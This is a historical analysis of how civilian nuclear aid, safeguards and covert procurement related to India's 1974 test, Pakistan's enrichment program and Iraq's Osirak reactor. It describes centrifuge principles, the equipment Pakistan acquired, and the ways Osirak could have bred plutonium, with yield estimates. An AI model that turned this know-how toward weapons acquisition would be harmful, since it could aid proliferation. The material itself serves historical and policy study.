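Canada was asking France for stricter terms than it had obtained for CIRUS. Canadian officials discussed whether uranium producers alone should bear the burden of safeguards and the possible loss of business, in a policy paper published by the National Security Archive.

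Tarapur came under safeguards despite the French offer. General Electric won the order, and an agreement of 8 August 1963 gave the United States rights of inspection and access. Washington also offered generous terms. Sisco's papers list a loan of about $73 million, repayable over thirty years, and a promise to supply all the enriched uranium the station needed for twenty-five years. India did not have to pay for the first load, worth about $15 million, until 1973. India also recorded in the agreement that it accepted controls on the equipment only because the station would run solely on American fuel. This preserved Bhabha's principle that controls should apply to what the supplier had sent and not spread to India's own industry.

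The United States could insist on inspections at Tarapur because India could not make enriched uranium. Canada lacked that advantage at CIRUS, which ran on natural uranium that India could mine. By 1963 Canada was also selling India the Rajasthan reactor, so it had little commercial reason to renegotiate the older, weaker CIRUS terms.

### How an explosion came to count as peaceful

When India made its CIRUS promises in 1956, hardly anyone had proposed a nuclear explosion as a peaceful use of atomic energy. The United States officially adopted the idea in 1957 with Project Plowshare, a program to develop nuclear explosives for digging harbours and canals and freeing natural gas from rock. Its Sedan test in July 1962 blew a crater nearly 400 metres wide in the Nevada desert. The Soviet Union started a similar program. The US Atomic Energy Commission devoted a chapter of its annual report for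 1968 to "Peaceful Nuclear Explosives", next to one on the uses of isotopes.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, went further by promising member countries without nuclear weapons a share in the "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions". Under Article V, they would pay as little as possible for the devices and nothing for the research behind them. But Article II forbade them to make nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", so they could have a canal dug for them with a nuclear explosive but could not build the explosive themselves.

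India refused to sign, so neither article bound it. Its officials told the Americans that using nuclear explosives to build canals or reservoirs would not violate a promise of peaceful purposes. On this view, if American engineers could peacefully dig a harbour with a nuclear device, Indian engineers could too. Sarkar calls this the "Plowshare loophole".

The Americans replied that any nuclear explosive, whatever its owner intends, can also destroy a city, so a country that develops one has in effect developed a weapon. An American explosion in Nevada gave the United States no new power, whereas a first Indian explosion would show that India could make a bomb. The American argument about the danger is hard to answer, but India had promised in 1956 to limit its purposes, and the Americans were now reading that promise as a limit on its capabilities. The treaty names explosive devices separately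 because a ban on weapons alone might have left them out.

American officials also considered offering to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions for India. In the US government's *National Security Study Memorandum 156* (1972), an interagency group noted that this could weaken an offer already open to countries that had signed the treaty. The group also thought India would probably refuse if accepting meant it could not develop its own device.

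### The warnings before 1974

The suppliers had good reason to expect that India would describe a test as peaceful. American analysts had raised the possibility in an October 1965 estimate (Richelson 2006, *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*). Hughes had reported the short fuel cycle at CIRUS in 1964.

Canadian inspectors visited CIRUS in June 1968 and left worried. According to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022), which summarises declassified American documents, Canadian experts told US diplomats that the operators had irradiated fuel lightly enough to yield weapons-grade plutonium. The experts thought India could make up to 12 kg a year, close to the reactor's maximum output.

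Washington followed this up discreetly. In late June 1968, the US embassy in New Delhi sent a routine report that Canadian inspectors were generally satisfied with the unfinished Rajasthan station (Weathersby, 1968, in *GOI Nuclear Program*). On 5 July, the State Department told the US embassy in Ottawa that this report now made it proper to ask how satisfied the Canadians were with the results (*Indian Nuclear Program*, 1968). It told the embassy not to mention a Canadian diplomat's separate conversations with Americans in New Delhi.

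Around September 1970 India stopped releasing statistics on its plutonium production. Canadian officials later called this a "blackout", according to *US Embassy Canada cable 391 to State Department, 'India's Nuclear Intentions'* (1972). The United States then gave India a formal note on peaceful explosions. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) dates the note to October 1970, based on a cable written sixteen months later. The copy in Sisco's papers is dated 16 November and addressed to the Indian Atomic Energy Commission in Bombay. That copy is better evidence of the date than the recollection in the cable.

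The Americans said in the note that developing peaceful nuclear explosives was "tantamount" to developing nuclear weapons. They specifically ruled out using CIRUS plutonium in such a device "for any purpose". Indian officials answered that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, according to Firstpost. Each side therefore knew how the other interpreted peaceful use.

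Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau and other Canadians warned India directly not to use Canadian plutonium for any kind of nuclear device. The National Security Archive attributes Trudeau's warning to the plutonium blackout. It also contrasts Canada's message, which came from its head of government, with the State Department's lower-level note. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, replied to Trudeau in 1971 that neither government could change their joint obligations alone. She saw no need to interpret the agreements in light of a hypothetical event.

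In 1971, officials from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency met Canadian diplomats to discuss a State Department paper on India's capabilities and intentions. According to a summary in *Pages 76-64 from FCO 66324* (2023), Pakistan was also pressing the subject at the UN General Assembly.

By January 1972 American intelligence had received several reports that India was about to test a nuclear device. The State Department's intelligence bureau warned that India might well succeed if it tried to hide its preparations, because Washington had given the subject a "relatively modest priority". But Canadian officials thought India could not test without giving some sign. In June Ryohei Murata, a Japanese diplomat, told the Americans that India had decided to test and would do so in the Thar Desert of Rajasthan. He was right about the place and close to right about the decision. American officials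 discounted his account because it was not his foreign ministry's official view.

### "Roughly even"

In a Special National Intelligence Estimate of August 1972, the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that India could explode a nuclear device within a few days to a year of deciding to, and already had enough plutonium for 10 to 12 bombs. They saw a "roughly even" chance that India would test a device "in the next several years" and call the explosion peaceful.

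After the test, the intelligence community reviewed its own performance. According to the National Security Archive, the reviewers complained of "waffling judgments" in the estimate and argued that the evidence had supported odds of 60-40 in favour of a decision to test. The Archive describes the August forecast as the odds that India had already decided, but the forecast's text is about whether India would test over several years. This makes the forecast look slightly better, because the analysts were not estimating whether India had decided by August.

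The timing still counts against them. The historian George Perkovich, whom the Archive quotes, conjectures that Indian scientists began concentrated work on the device in spring 1972 and that Mrs Gandhi formally approved final preparations that September, a month after the estimate.

An estimate of 60-40 instead of 50-50 would probably not have changed American policy. The reviewers' complaints about effort are more serious. Intelligence reporting on the subject declined in the 20 months before the test, and different agencies each assumed that another was looking for hard evidence. In spring 1973 John Pinajian, the US Atomic Energy Commission's representative in India, grew suspicious after Raja Ramanna, the director of the Trombay centre, refused to let him in for an experiment that the Indian commission had approved. Pinajian told the American consul in Bombay that India "may well have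 decided" to test. Five months before the explosion, the US embassy in New Delhi reported that an early test was less likely than in previous years.

### Did India break its word?

India exploded the device at 8 a.m. on 18 May 1974. At 10 a.m. Foreign Secretary Kewal Singh told the American chargé d'affaires, the first foreign diplomat he informed, that India had carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion (US Embassy in India's *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*).

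India's defence was that it had never accepted the suppliers' definition of "peaceful" and had told them so. The American record supports this. On the day of the test, Schneider reviewed what Indian officials had said about their nuclear policy to see how straightforward they had been. They had spoken only of studies, which Mrs Gandhi said in May 1973 included "the ecological and geological aspects of nuclear explosives", and had not revealed what India would do. On the question of candour, Schneider wrote, "We find no dissimulation here." But in the same cable he wrote that if the plutonium had come from CIRUS, the United States had "a problem" with India over the heavy-water contract.

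Canada and the United States relied heavily on their warnings. India could not claim ignorance after receiving them, but Mrs Gandhi had a point when she told Trudeau that one party cannot change an agreement by announcing how it reads it. The suppliers have a better argument based on what everyone wanted in 1956. In their policy paper on safeguards, Canadian officials described the essential aim as keeping uranium supplied for peaceful uses out of "the manufacture of atomic weapons". A country that builds and tests a working nuclear explosive has done much of what those officials wanted to prevent, even if it calls the test an experiment.

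India's reading also depends on its purpose having been peaceful. Some physical evidence fitted the official account. Richelson reported that Milo Nordyke of Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, studied the explosion shortly afterwards. Nordyke took India's figures for depth and yield as given, and inferred from the crater and the lack of venting that the device had gone off in hard, dry rock. Engineers might use a peaceful explosion to excavate that kind of rock, but anyone testing a bomb underground might choose it too.

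Evidence of India's motives, however, suggests that the 1974 test was not purely peaceful. In 1972 American officials thought the desire for status was India's strongest incentive to test, and listed deterrence of China among the arguments Indian policymakers were weighing. The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'* describes Indian papers in which strategists worried about China's repeated tests from 1964 onwards. In 1997 Ramanna, who had led the work on the device, said publicly that the 1974 test had been of a bomb and was not all that peaceful.

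Ramanna spoke 23 years after the event, and "bomb" may describe only the physics of the device, which nobody disputes. That reading is compatible with Subramanian's view that India had not configured the device as a weapon. Still, if India wanted the explosive for digging canals, it would be odd to spend years developing it and then dig none. Most likely, India was open about how it interpreted the promise but much less open about why it wanted the explosion. If the main purpose was to show that it could make a bomb, India broke the promise even by its own definition. CIRUS would then be a case of diversion, but proving it depends on motive, which inspectors of nuclear material could not have measured.

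US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger treated the matter as settled when it suited him. *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week*, published by the Canadian peace group Artistes pour la Paix, quotes him as telling reporters that the material "was diverted" from a Canadian reactor without appropriate safeguards. He did not mention the American heavy water.

After the 1974 test, Canadian inspectors privately told an American science attaché that they believed the Rajasthan station had added some material to India's weapons-grade stock. According to a cable published by the National Security Archive, they believed this because operators had removed at least "several" fuel bundles after much less use than normal. The inspectors accepted that the 1974 device might not have contained any Rajasthan plutonium. A few early removals are weak evidence of diversion in a new reactor,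 where operators also take out defective fuel. But a diversion at Rajasthan would have broken much stricter terms than those for CIRUS.

### The leverage the suppliers did not use

The legal analysis in Sisco's papers identified one significant penalty the United States could impose through its nuclear agreements, which was to stop sending enriched uranium for Tarapur. Unless France or the Soviet Union replaced the fuel, the station would eventually have to close, and India would lose up to 400 megawatts of electricity. India might then refuse to pay the roughly $88 million it owed for the station and its first fuel. The lawyers also said Washington would have no legal basis for stopping its deliveries if India's plutonium came from a reactor the United States had not assisted. They thought CIRUS was the likely source, because inspectors covered the other American-assisted reactors.

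The Americans never turned this into a clear threat. Their November 1970 note named no penalty. In the 1972 study, the US government group suggested "pointing out (but not threatening)" that a test would lead to a review of cooperation. It judged American influence "marginal" and feared that too visible an effort would hasten the test. Relations were already poor after the 1971 war, in which Washington had favoured Pakistan. Nixon and Kissinger also had little interest in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Canada went further and said it would penalise India's nuclear program if India tested, though it kept supplying India in the meantime.

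American officials hoped the Soviet Union might do better, since it had the most influence in New Delhi. Hungarian diplomatic documents summarised by the National Security Archive indicate that Moscow did try to discourage a test. It did not criticise India afterwards.

The suppliers and India had never agreed whether India's peaceful-use promise allowed an explosion, so the suppliers had no clear promise to rely on. They noticed the early fuel removals and the missing statistics on plutonium, and by the autumn of 1972 American officials had correctly predicted which reactor India would use, what it would call the test and how it would defend itself. They had less than two years to tell India that it would lose the fuel for Tarapur if it carried out a test, but they did not.

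## How training, reactors and industrial contacts helped Pakistan

Pakistan's first nuclear weapons used highly enriched uranium, whereas India's 1974 device used plutonium. Canada had provided both countries with heavy-water reactors, but Pakistan enriched the uranium for its weapons at a centrifuge plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, which no foreign government had agreed to supply. Pakistan built the plant with designs that an engineer took from a Dutch company and equipment from European factories. It also received open civilian aid, French and Belgian help with reprocessing, and Chinese help that was partly military.

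### Training abroad and the first reactors

Pakistan founded its Atomic Energy Commission in 1956 and sent scientists abroad to train. In *Nuclear Proliferation Today*, Spector (1984) counted 37 who trained in the United States between 1955 and 1965. The Pakistani journalist Shahid-ur-Rehman wrote that 600 scientists and engineers went abroad between 1960 and 1967, and that 106 came back with doctorates. His figures appear in NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Chronology* (2011), which collects published claims without verifying them.

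In August 1955 the United States offered Pakistan $350,000 towards a small research reactor. The commission wanted a heavy-water reactor, either an American design called CP-5 or the Canadian NRX, on which Canada modelled CIRUS. Pakistan's finance ministry would not pay for one, and Washington would not supply the CP-5. Pakistan instead got PARR-1, a 5-megawatt reactor that ran on highly enriched uranium in ordinary water. This fuel contains little uranium-238, so PARR-1, unlike CIRUS, made hardly any plutonium. PARR-1 was under IAEA safeguards, and Spector thought it had helped the weapons program only by training staff.

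KANUPP, the power reactor at Karachi, was a more serious risk. Canadian General Electric signed the contract in May 1965, and Canada financed it with a $33 million soft loan and $24 million in credit. According to Rehman, the talks had stalled for more than a year because Pakistan wanted the terms India had obtained from Canada. Canada insisted on inspections only because the reactor was part of an aid package, and was willing to drop them if Pakistan itself paid for the reactor. Pakistan accepted the loan and the inspections, and a 1969 agreement brought in the IAEA. KANUPP entered service in 1972 with Canadian fuel and American heavy water.

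Most of this training took place before Pakistan decided to build a bomb. The political scientist Ashok Kapur found that Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then foreign minister, argued for a weapons option in the 1960s but lost to the finance ministry, the president and the Atomic Energy Commission. Bhutto took power in December 1971, after India defeated Pakistan in war. The next month he gathered the country's leading scientists in Multan and asked for a nuclear device within three years. He replaced the commission's chairman, who reportedly opposed nuclear weapons, with Munir Ahmad Khan, who had been working at the IAEA in Vienna.

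Some of the scientists then moved easily from civilian to military work. In October 1972 two theoretical physicists, Riazuddin and Masud, returned from the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Italy and began calculations for a bomb. Riazuddin later visited the Library of Congress in Washington to collect published material on the Manhattan Project. He compared his group to tailors who work out how much cloth a suit needs. None of this breached the terms under which Pakistan had received its reactors.

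### The French reprocessing contract

In 1969 Britain's atomic energy authority agreed to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant that could separate 360 grams of plutonium a year, and trained five Pakistani scientists. At that rate, separating 8 kg would have taken 22 years. But the trainees reported that Pakistan could buy the key parts, make the rest and enlarge the plant itself. By Rehman's account, the commission dropped the British plan in 1972 and approached Belgian and French companies. In March 1973 three of the commission's staff went to the Belgian firm Belgonucléaire, where they trained in reprocessing and helped design a pilot plant.

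In October 1974 the French firm SGN contracted to build a much larger plant at Chashma. SGN would provide blueprints and some equipment, help Pakistan buy the rest, and help start the plant. The plant was to handle 100 tonnes of used fuel a year, more than five times what KANUPP discharged. Pakistan announced new power reactors that might have justified this capacity, but built none of them on schedule. Spector concluded that French officials could hardly have misunderstood the plant's purpose.

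Under American pressure, France required safeguards on the Chashma plant and on any other reprocessing plant that Pakistan built within twenty years using the same basic process. This was a rare attempt to make a safeguards pledge cover knowledge as well as equipment. Meanwhile, Pakistan was secretly building a smaller plant called New Labs, beside its research centre near Rawalpindi, with help from Belgonucléaire and SGN. If New Labs used the same process, the clause should have covered it, but Pakistan refused to let inspectors in.

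Washington also tried to stop the sale altogether. In August 1976 Kissinger offered Bhutto about a hundred attack aircraft to give up the plant, but Bhutto refused. France began to delay in June 1977, after American officials produced new evidence that Pakistan wanted the plant for weapons. It then proposed changing the design so that the plutonium would come out mixed with uranium. A bomb-maker would have needed an extra chemical step to separate them, but this was not a strong barrier. Pakistan rejected the change, arguing that it would have to tear down much of what it had built and that the method was unproven. In August 1978 France stopped work under the contract.

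By then Pakistan had blueprints and specifications. The Federation of American Scientists page *Chasma CHASNUPP* also says that some important information had arrived. It is less clear what equipment had arrived. In spring 1977 France was still planning to send the machine that chops up used fuel at the start of reprocessing. A State Department telegram of late 1978 reported that two French technicians were still at Chashma but were doing only civil engineering, and that Pakistan might find the sensitive technology impossible to develop alone. According to Spector, however, SGN staff kept helping with construction and French suppliers kept sending goods until late 1979. One analyst cited by the National Security Archive (2011) called what the French left behind an "empty shell". It stayed that way for decades, although work had resumed by 2011.

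New Labs mattered more. American intelligence reported in 1980 that the plant was nearly complete and could separate 10 to 20 kg of plutonium a year, but by mid-1984 it still did not appear to be running. Pakistan had no used fuel it could process there without being detected, because inspectors monitored both of its reactors.

Pakistan later got spent fuel outside safeguards from its reactors at Khushab. Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission began building the first, a heavy-water reactor with a thermal output of about 50 megawatts, in the mid-1980s. Its design probably followed NRX and CIRUS or the British Magnox type. It started up between 1996 and 1998, and Pakistan had added three more by 2015. By the calculation used for CIRUS, a 50-megawatt reactor running at 70 per cent of full output makes about 11.5 kg of plutonium a year. The Belgian and French help with reprocessing therefore probably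 contributed to Pakistan's later arsenal, but it produced results too late for the first weapons.

### Centrifuge designs from the Netherlands

A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when warmed, at very high speed. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, collect near the wall, so the gas near the axis becomes richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect thousands and pass the enriched gas from each to the next. URENCO, a British, Dutch and West German consortium, was building such a plant at Almelo in the Netherlands to make low-enriched fuel for power stations.

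Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who had been training in the Netherlands and Belgium since 1963. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked on the URENCO centrifuges. Much of what is public about his time there comes from *The Islamic Bomb*, a 1981 book by the journalists Steve Weissman and Herbert Krosney, which NTI summarises. The Dutch security service cleared him after a cursory check, and he visited the centrifuge works within about a week of starting.

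FDO later asked Khan to translate secret German documents on an advance in centrifuge design. He spent 16 days at Almelo on the translation, toured the plant repeatedly, and took notes at his desk in a script his colleagues could not read. (NTI dates the translation to autumn 1974 in one entry and autumn 1975 in another, both citing the same book.) In September 1974 he wrote to Bhutto, offering his expertise and urging him to take the uranium route. He then sent drawings, plant layouts and lists of suppliers through S. A. Butt, a Pakistani scientist posted to the embassy in the Netherlands.

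In October 1975 Khan asked a colleague to photograph centrifuge drawings he kept at home. The colleague refused and reported him, and the Dutch economics ministry asked FDO to move Khan to less sensitive work. He left for Pakistan on 15 December. Spector reported that a later Dutch government investigation found Khan had passed on secret technical data and detailed equipment lists.

No government authorised Khan's transfer of the designs, so it does not count as civilian nuclear assistance. But he could take them only because a civilian industry had developed them and hired him to work near them. He came to the job through European universities and a private employer, not through Pakistan's nuclear training program.

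Pakistan's commission was already considering enrichment before Khan came home. Its chairman ordered a study in October 1974, a month after Khan's letter, and the engineer Bashiruddin Mahmood recommended centrifuges in November. Bhutto approved a $450 million weapons program in February 1975, with a centrifuge plant as one of its main parts. Because the letter came first, it is hard to say whether the commission would have chosen centrifuges without Khan. Khan found Mahmood's progress too slow, threatened to resign, and took over the project in July 1976.

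### Buying the parts in Europe

Khan's lists named the firms that made the parts and materials Pakistan could not make itself, so its agents could go to those firms directly. The main purchases are well documented.

| Equipment | Supplier | Use in the enrichment program |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 hardened steel tubes | Van Doorne Transmissie, Netherlands | Building the centrifuges |
| High-vacuum valves | Vakuum Apparat Technik, Switzerland | Controlling the flow of gas |
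| Gasification and solidification unit | CORA Engineering, Switzerland | Turning uranium hexafluoride into gas and back into a solid |
| More than 60 inverters | Emerson Electric, Britain | Regulating the centrifuges |
| Uranium conversion plant | CES Kalthof, West Germany | Making uranium hexafluoride |

The Dutch, Swiss and British sales were arguably legal. Supplier governments had agreed to export items on a "trigger list" only under safeguards, but the list covered specifically nuclear equipment and left out valves, tubes and inverters, which ordinary industry also uses. Swiss officials claimed they had no legal power to intervene. CORA's unit was so large that it took three transport aircraft to carry it to Pakistan, and the company sent engineers to service it. West Germany, however, declared the export of the German conversion plant illegal. The plant's nominal buyer was a Pakistani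 textile firm.

The order for British inverters became public by chance. In July 1978 Frank Allaun, a Labour member of parliament, asked in the House of Commons why a British company was exporting equipment that matched what British Nuclear Fuels used. He said he had heard of the order from "a friend who had a friend". The government replied that the items were not on its export control list. It later banned such exports and asked other suppliers to do the same, but at least one shipment had already gone.

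American officials were slow to take the centrifuges seriously. In September 1978 the State Department knew that Pakistan was "shopping around" for the technology but stressed the "enormous" difficulty of making it work. In December the CIA warned that Pakistan might succeed in acquiring the main missing components. By then the United States and Britain had begun a diplomatic campaign to stop the sales. Washington sent about 300 protests and requests to other suppliers over three years, according to the National Security Archive.

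Kahuta also needed uranium that inspectors did not track. Pakistan had some of its own, and press reports in 1979 claimed that Libya had passed Pakistan as much as 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger. Because Libya had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Niger apparently assumed that IAEA safeguards covered Libya's imports. But Libya had not yet concluded the safeguards agreement that the treaty required, so the IAEA was not monitoring those imports.

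### What China contributed

The evidence for Chinese military help is an American intelligence judgement. Battle's *India and Pakistan* summarises a State Department paper of June 1983 that found "unambiguous evidence" that Pakistan was developing nuclear weapons. American officials had also concluded that China and Pakistan had cooperated on producing fissile material, and possibly on designing a nuclear device. The summary gives no quantities or starting date, so we cannot tell from it how much time China saved Pakistan.

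If the judgement about fissile material is right, Chinese help came early enough to matter for the first weapons. Any Chinese help with the design would have built on existing Pakistani work. Rehman reports that Pakistani scientists chose an implosion device in December 1973, and that by March 1974 a team at Wah, near Rawalpindi, was working on the conventional explosives to trigger it.

China's civilian help is publicly documented and mostly came later. China supplied two power reactors at Chashma under contracts signed in 1990 and 2000, and then two more, both under IAEA safeguards, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan*. The third and fourth reactors were disputed because China had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, and the group bars nuclear sales to Pakistan. China argued that it had promised these reactors before it joined. Pakistan was already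 enriching uranium when China signed the first contract, so none of these reactors could have supplied its first bomb material.

### KANUPP after the Canadian cut-off

After India's 1974 test, Canada asked Pakistan to accept much wider controls. Canadian officials feared that KANUPP's used fuel would end up in the French reprocessing plant. In February 1976 Bhutto discussed the new terms with Trudeau in Canada and refused them. On 23 December Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with Pakistan. Pakistan lost fuel, heavy water, spare parts and technical information, according to FAS's *Karachi / KANUPP*. Only Canadian manufacturers made the type of fuel the reactor used.

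*Experience in the Manufacture and Performance of CANDU Fuel for KANUPP*, by Salim, Ahmed and Butt of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, describes how the operators began by making their remaining fuel last longer. From April 1977 they let the reaction concentrate in the middle of the core, which increased the average burn-up of the fuel from about 6,560 to 7,985 megawatt-days per tonne. They had to lower the plant's maximum output from 137 to 105 megawatts of electricity to avoid overheating the central fuel.

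Meanwhile, Pakistan learned to make its own reactor fuel. Between 1973 and 1975, before Canada left, its scientists studied how to turn uranium concentrate into reactor-grade uranium dioxide. They opened a pilot plant for this in 1978 and loaded the first Pakistani fuel in July 1980. By August 1990 all the fuel in the core was Pakistani. Salim and colleagues credit domestic effort, while Spector thought such a complex plant almost certainly required outside help. The program did at least depend on foreign materials. In October 1981 American customs officers arrested a retired Pakistani colonel at a New York airport as he tried to smuggle out zirconium, the metal that encases the fuel.

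Canada's withdrawal left Pakistan with less electricity, but it also made KANUPP harder to inspect. As long as all the fuel came from Canada, inspectors knew how many bundles had entered the country and could count them in storage, in the reactor and in the used-fuel pond. Pakistan did not let the IAEA into its new fuel plant, so it could have run extra bundles through the reactor without the inspectors counting them, which would have given it unmonitored plutonium.

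In October 1981 Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's Director General, told its Board that under existing arrangements the agency could no longer certify that nobody had diverted material from KANUPP. According to Spector, this was the agency's first such finding. *Diversion of Nuclear Fuel for Arms May Go Undetected U.S. Admits*, a newspaper report of December 1981, described it more mildly as a warning that the agency might soon be unable to account for everything. American officials were also investigating problems in the fuel accounts and cameras that failed unusually often. Pakistan agreed to most of the new monitoring equipment in November 1982, and the IAEA considered its safeguards adequate again in March 1983.

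No one has shown that Pakistan took safeguarded material for weapons, but the gap in coverage means that no one can fully rule it out. Spector estimated that any diversion would have yielded enough plutonium for one or two devices at most. KANUPP ran only intermittently for much of the period, the fuel plant reportedly made trivial amounts of fuel, and the inspectors' remaining measures blocked some routes for diversion. Pakistan also apparently had no working plant for separating the plutonium.

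A 2010 news report in the NTI chronology claimed that the IAEA had helped Pakistan develop its uranium mines after 1998, and that Pakistan had used uranium from them for weapons. If so, Pakistan broke its pledge not to use the agency's help for weapons. But the uranium came from Pakistan's own deposits, and the country already had nuclear weapons by then.

### Trained staff or stolen designs

Bhutto credited training. In a testament written while awaiting execution in 1978, he said he had sent thousands of nuclear scientists abroad, and added, "Now we have the brainpower, we have the nuclear power plant in Karachi." He had reason to exaggerate his role, and "thousands" is far above Rehman's figure of 600. But staff from the civilian commission did fill many important posts. They designed the device, started the centrifuge project and later built the Khushab reactors. They also gained years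 of practice in working without a supplier by running KANUPP without Canada's help.

Pakistan's first weapons used enriched uranium, which it produced with stolen designs and covertly bought parts. This supports the case that theft and covert buying mattered more than civilian assistance. Pakistanis had trained in reprocessing in Britain and Belgium, and Pakistan had French blueprints for a reprocessing plant, but in 1978 American officials still believed that it lacked the skills and industry to finish the plant soon. For enrichment, Khan's drawings spared its engineers years of trial and error, and his supplier lists let them buy much of what they could not make.

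This comparison somewhat understates what the trained staff contributed. The plutonium route stalled partly because inspectors were monitoring the only fuel available for it. Safeguards on KANUPP seem to have achieved much of what Canada wanted, but Pakistan got around them by using enriched uranium instead. To turn stolen designs and imported parts into a weapon, it still needed people who could assemble thousands of centrifuges and design an explosive. The training made the program possible, but the designs and parts probably determined which material Pakistan produced first and how soon. Chinese help may have shortened the work further.

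How much civilian aid is to blame depends on what would have happened without it. Pakistan would have had far fewer people with reactor experience, but its physicists and engineers could still have studied at foreign universities, as Khan did. Khan is also a poor example of the dangers of official aid, since no supplier government chose to teach him centrifuge design.

Governments responded once they understood what Pakistan was doing. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 because of Kahuta. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, it reversed course and mainly warned Pakistan that a nuclear test would end American help. By 1981 it was offering a six-year aid package with forty F-16 fighters. Even a firmer response would have come too late to stop the designs from leaving the Netherlands.

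The promise was the first condition to fail. Pakistan's pledges on PARR-1 and KANUPP covered reactors, fuel and plutonium, most of which inspectors could check by counting. The only comparable pledge on what its scientists learned abroad was the French clause on copied reprocessing plants, and Pakistan kept inspectors out of New Labs anyway. Khan took home knowledge rather than uranium, so an audit of the uranium at Almelo would have found nothing missing. He had a security clearance from the Dutch state, but no obligation that Pakistan's suppliers could enforce once he was home.

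## How inspected facilities served Iraq's secret program

Iraq had accepted stricter controls than India or Pakistan. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, which put all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, and inspectors regularly visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons program, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. In 1990 it planned to build a bomb from reactor fuel that was under safeguards.

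### What Iraq received

According to the British Iraq Inquiry, Iraq told the UN in 1991 that its nuclear program began in 1956, just after the United States had announced a peaceful program. Iraq worked first with Western countries and then with the Soviet Union, which supplied a small research reactor in 1968.

Around the end of 1974 Iraq asked France for a much larger reactor. The political scientist Dan Reiter writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that Iraq wanted a gas-graphite reactor, which would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. In 1975 France agreed instead to sell a research reactor of its Osiris type and a small companion reactor. Iraq named them Tammuz-1 and Tammuz-2, but the larger is better known as Osirak. That September Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase "the first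 actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", and France still went ahead with the sale.

Osirak was to run on uranium enriched to 93 per cent, which can also be used in a bomb. In the late 1970s France developed a substitute fuel called Caramel, eventually enriched to only 7 per cent, and tried to change the contract to supply it instead, but Iraq refused. Caramel was not yet commercially available, so France kept to the original terms and sent one shipment of the 93 per cent fuel in 1980.

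| Supplier | What Iraq received | Size or amount |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Research reactor and fuel | 2 megawatts, later 5; fuel mostly at 80 per cent enrichment, some at 36 |
| France | Osirak (Tammuz-1) | 70 megawatts by design |
| France | Tammuz-2 and fuel for the pair | 39 fuel assemblies with about 12.5 kg of highly enriched uranium |
| Italy | Hot cells, shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material | Could have separated some plutonium |
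| Brazil, Niger, Portugal | Natural uranium | Part of a stock of nearly 400 tonnes that Iraq never reported |

The suppliers also provided experts and training. French experts were to run Osirak for some time before handing it over. Press reports from 1991, available as abstracts on acamedia.info, claim that the West German firm Interatom, a Siemens subsidiary, trained Iraqi staff. The reporters also suspected that Interatom had used a contract for industrial pipelines to pass on nuclear technology, but they offered little proof.

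### How Osirak could have made plutonium

Like the fuel in Pakistan's PARR-1, Osirak's highly enriched fuel would have made hardly any plutonium. To make it in quantity, the operators would have had to put natural or depleted uranium into the reactor. The IAEA's safeguards department had worked out the most effective way to do this while planning its inspections, and its head, Gruemm, described the method in a December 1981 article, *Safeguards and Tamuz*. The operators would remove the reflectors, which send escaping neutrons back into the core, and place 15 to 20 uranium elements among the fuel. They would then surround the core with a blanket of more uranium.

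Gruemm calculated that Osirak, in the best arrangement, could have made one or two significant quantities of plutonium a year, or 8 to 16 kg. Other estimates collected by Reiter vary enormously. The highest comes from Jeremy Tamsett, who wrote what Reiter considers the best defence of Israel's decision to bomb the reactor.

| Estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| US Congressional Research Service, 1981 | Not given | 10–30 years for one warhead |
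| CIA, 1983, without a blanket | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, 1983, with a blanket | 10 kg | 10 months |
| Gruemm, 1981, best arrangement | 8–16 kg | 6–12 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 4 months |

The CIA's two figures suggest that much of the disagreement is about whether Iraq could have installed a blanket. Tamsett's figure of 25 kg is too high on any assumption. Running at 70 megawatts every day of the year, Osirak would have released 25,550 megawatt-days of heat. It would have needed to make almost 1 gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, more than CIRUS achieved with natural uranium throughout its core. Richard Wilson, an American physicist who visited the ruins, reported that equipment attached to Osirak would have limited it to 40 megawatts. At that power, even Israel's figure of 8 kg would have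 required about 0.55 grams per megawatt-day, with the reactor running every day.

### What the inspectors and technicians would have seen

IAEA inspectors counted the French fuel when it arrived in June 1980 and measured its enrichment. It amounted to about half a significant quantity, so they planned only two or three visits a year. If France sent enough to exceed one significant quantity, they intended to visit every two weeks and monitor the reactor with cameras between visits.

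Osirak's core sat in an open pool of water, where a visitor could see it. A uranium blanket for making plutonium might have needed extra cooling equipment, which would also have been visible. Reiter found that making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required moving highly radioactive rods, weighing up to 20 kg each, in and out of the pool about 1,200 times. French technicians were at the reactor continuously and filed daily reports, and Iraq had agreed to let them inspect the site until 1989. Making the plutonium would also have used up several cores of fuel a year, and only France supplied that fuel. Jeffrey Fields, writing for USC Dornsife, says France had pledged to shut the reactor down if it found Iraq using it for weapons.

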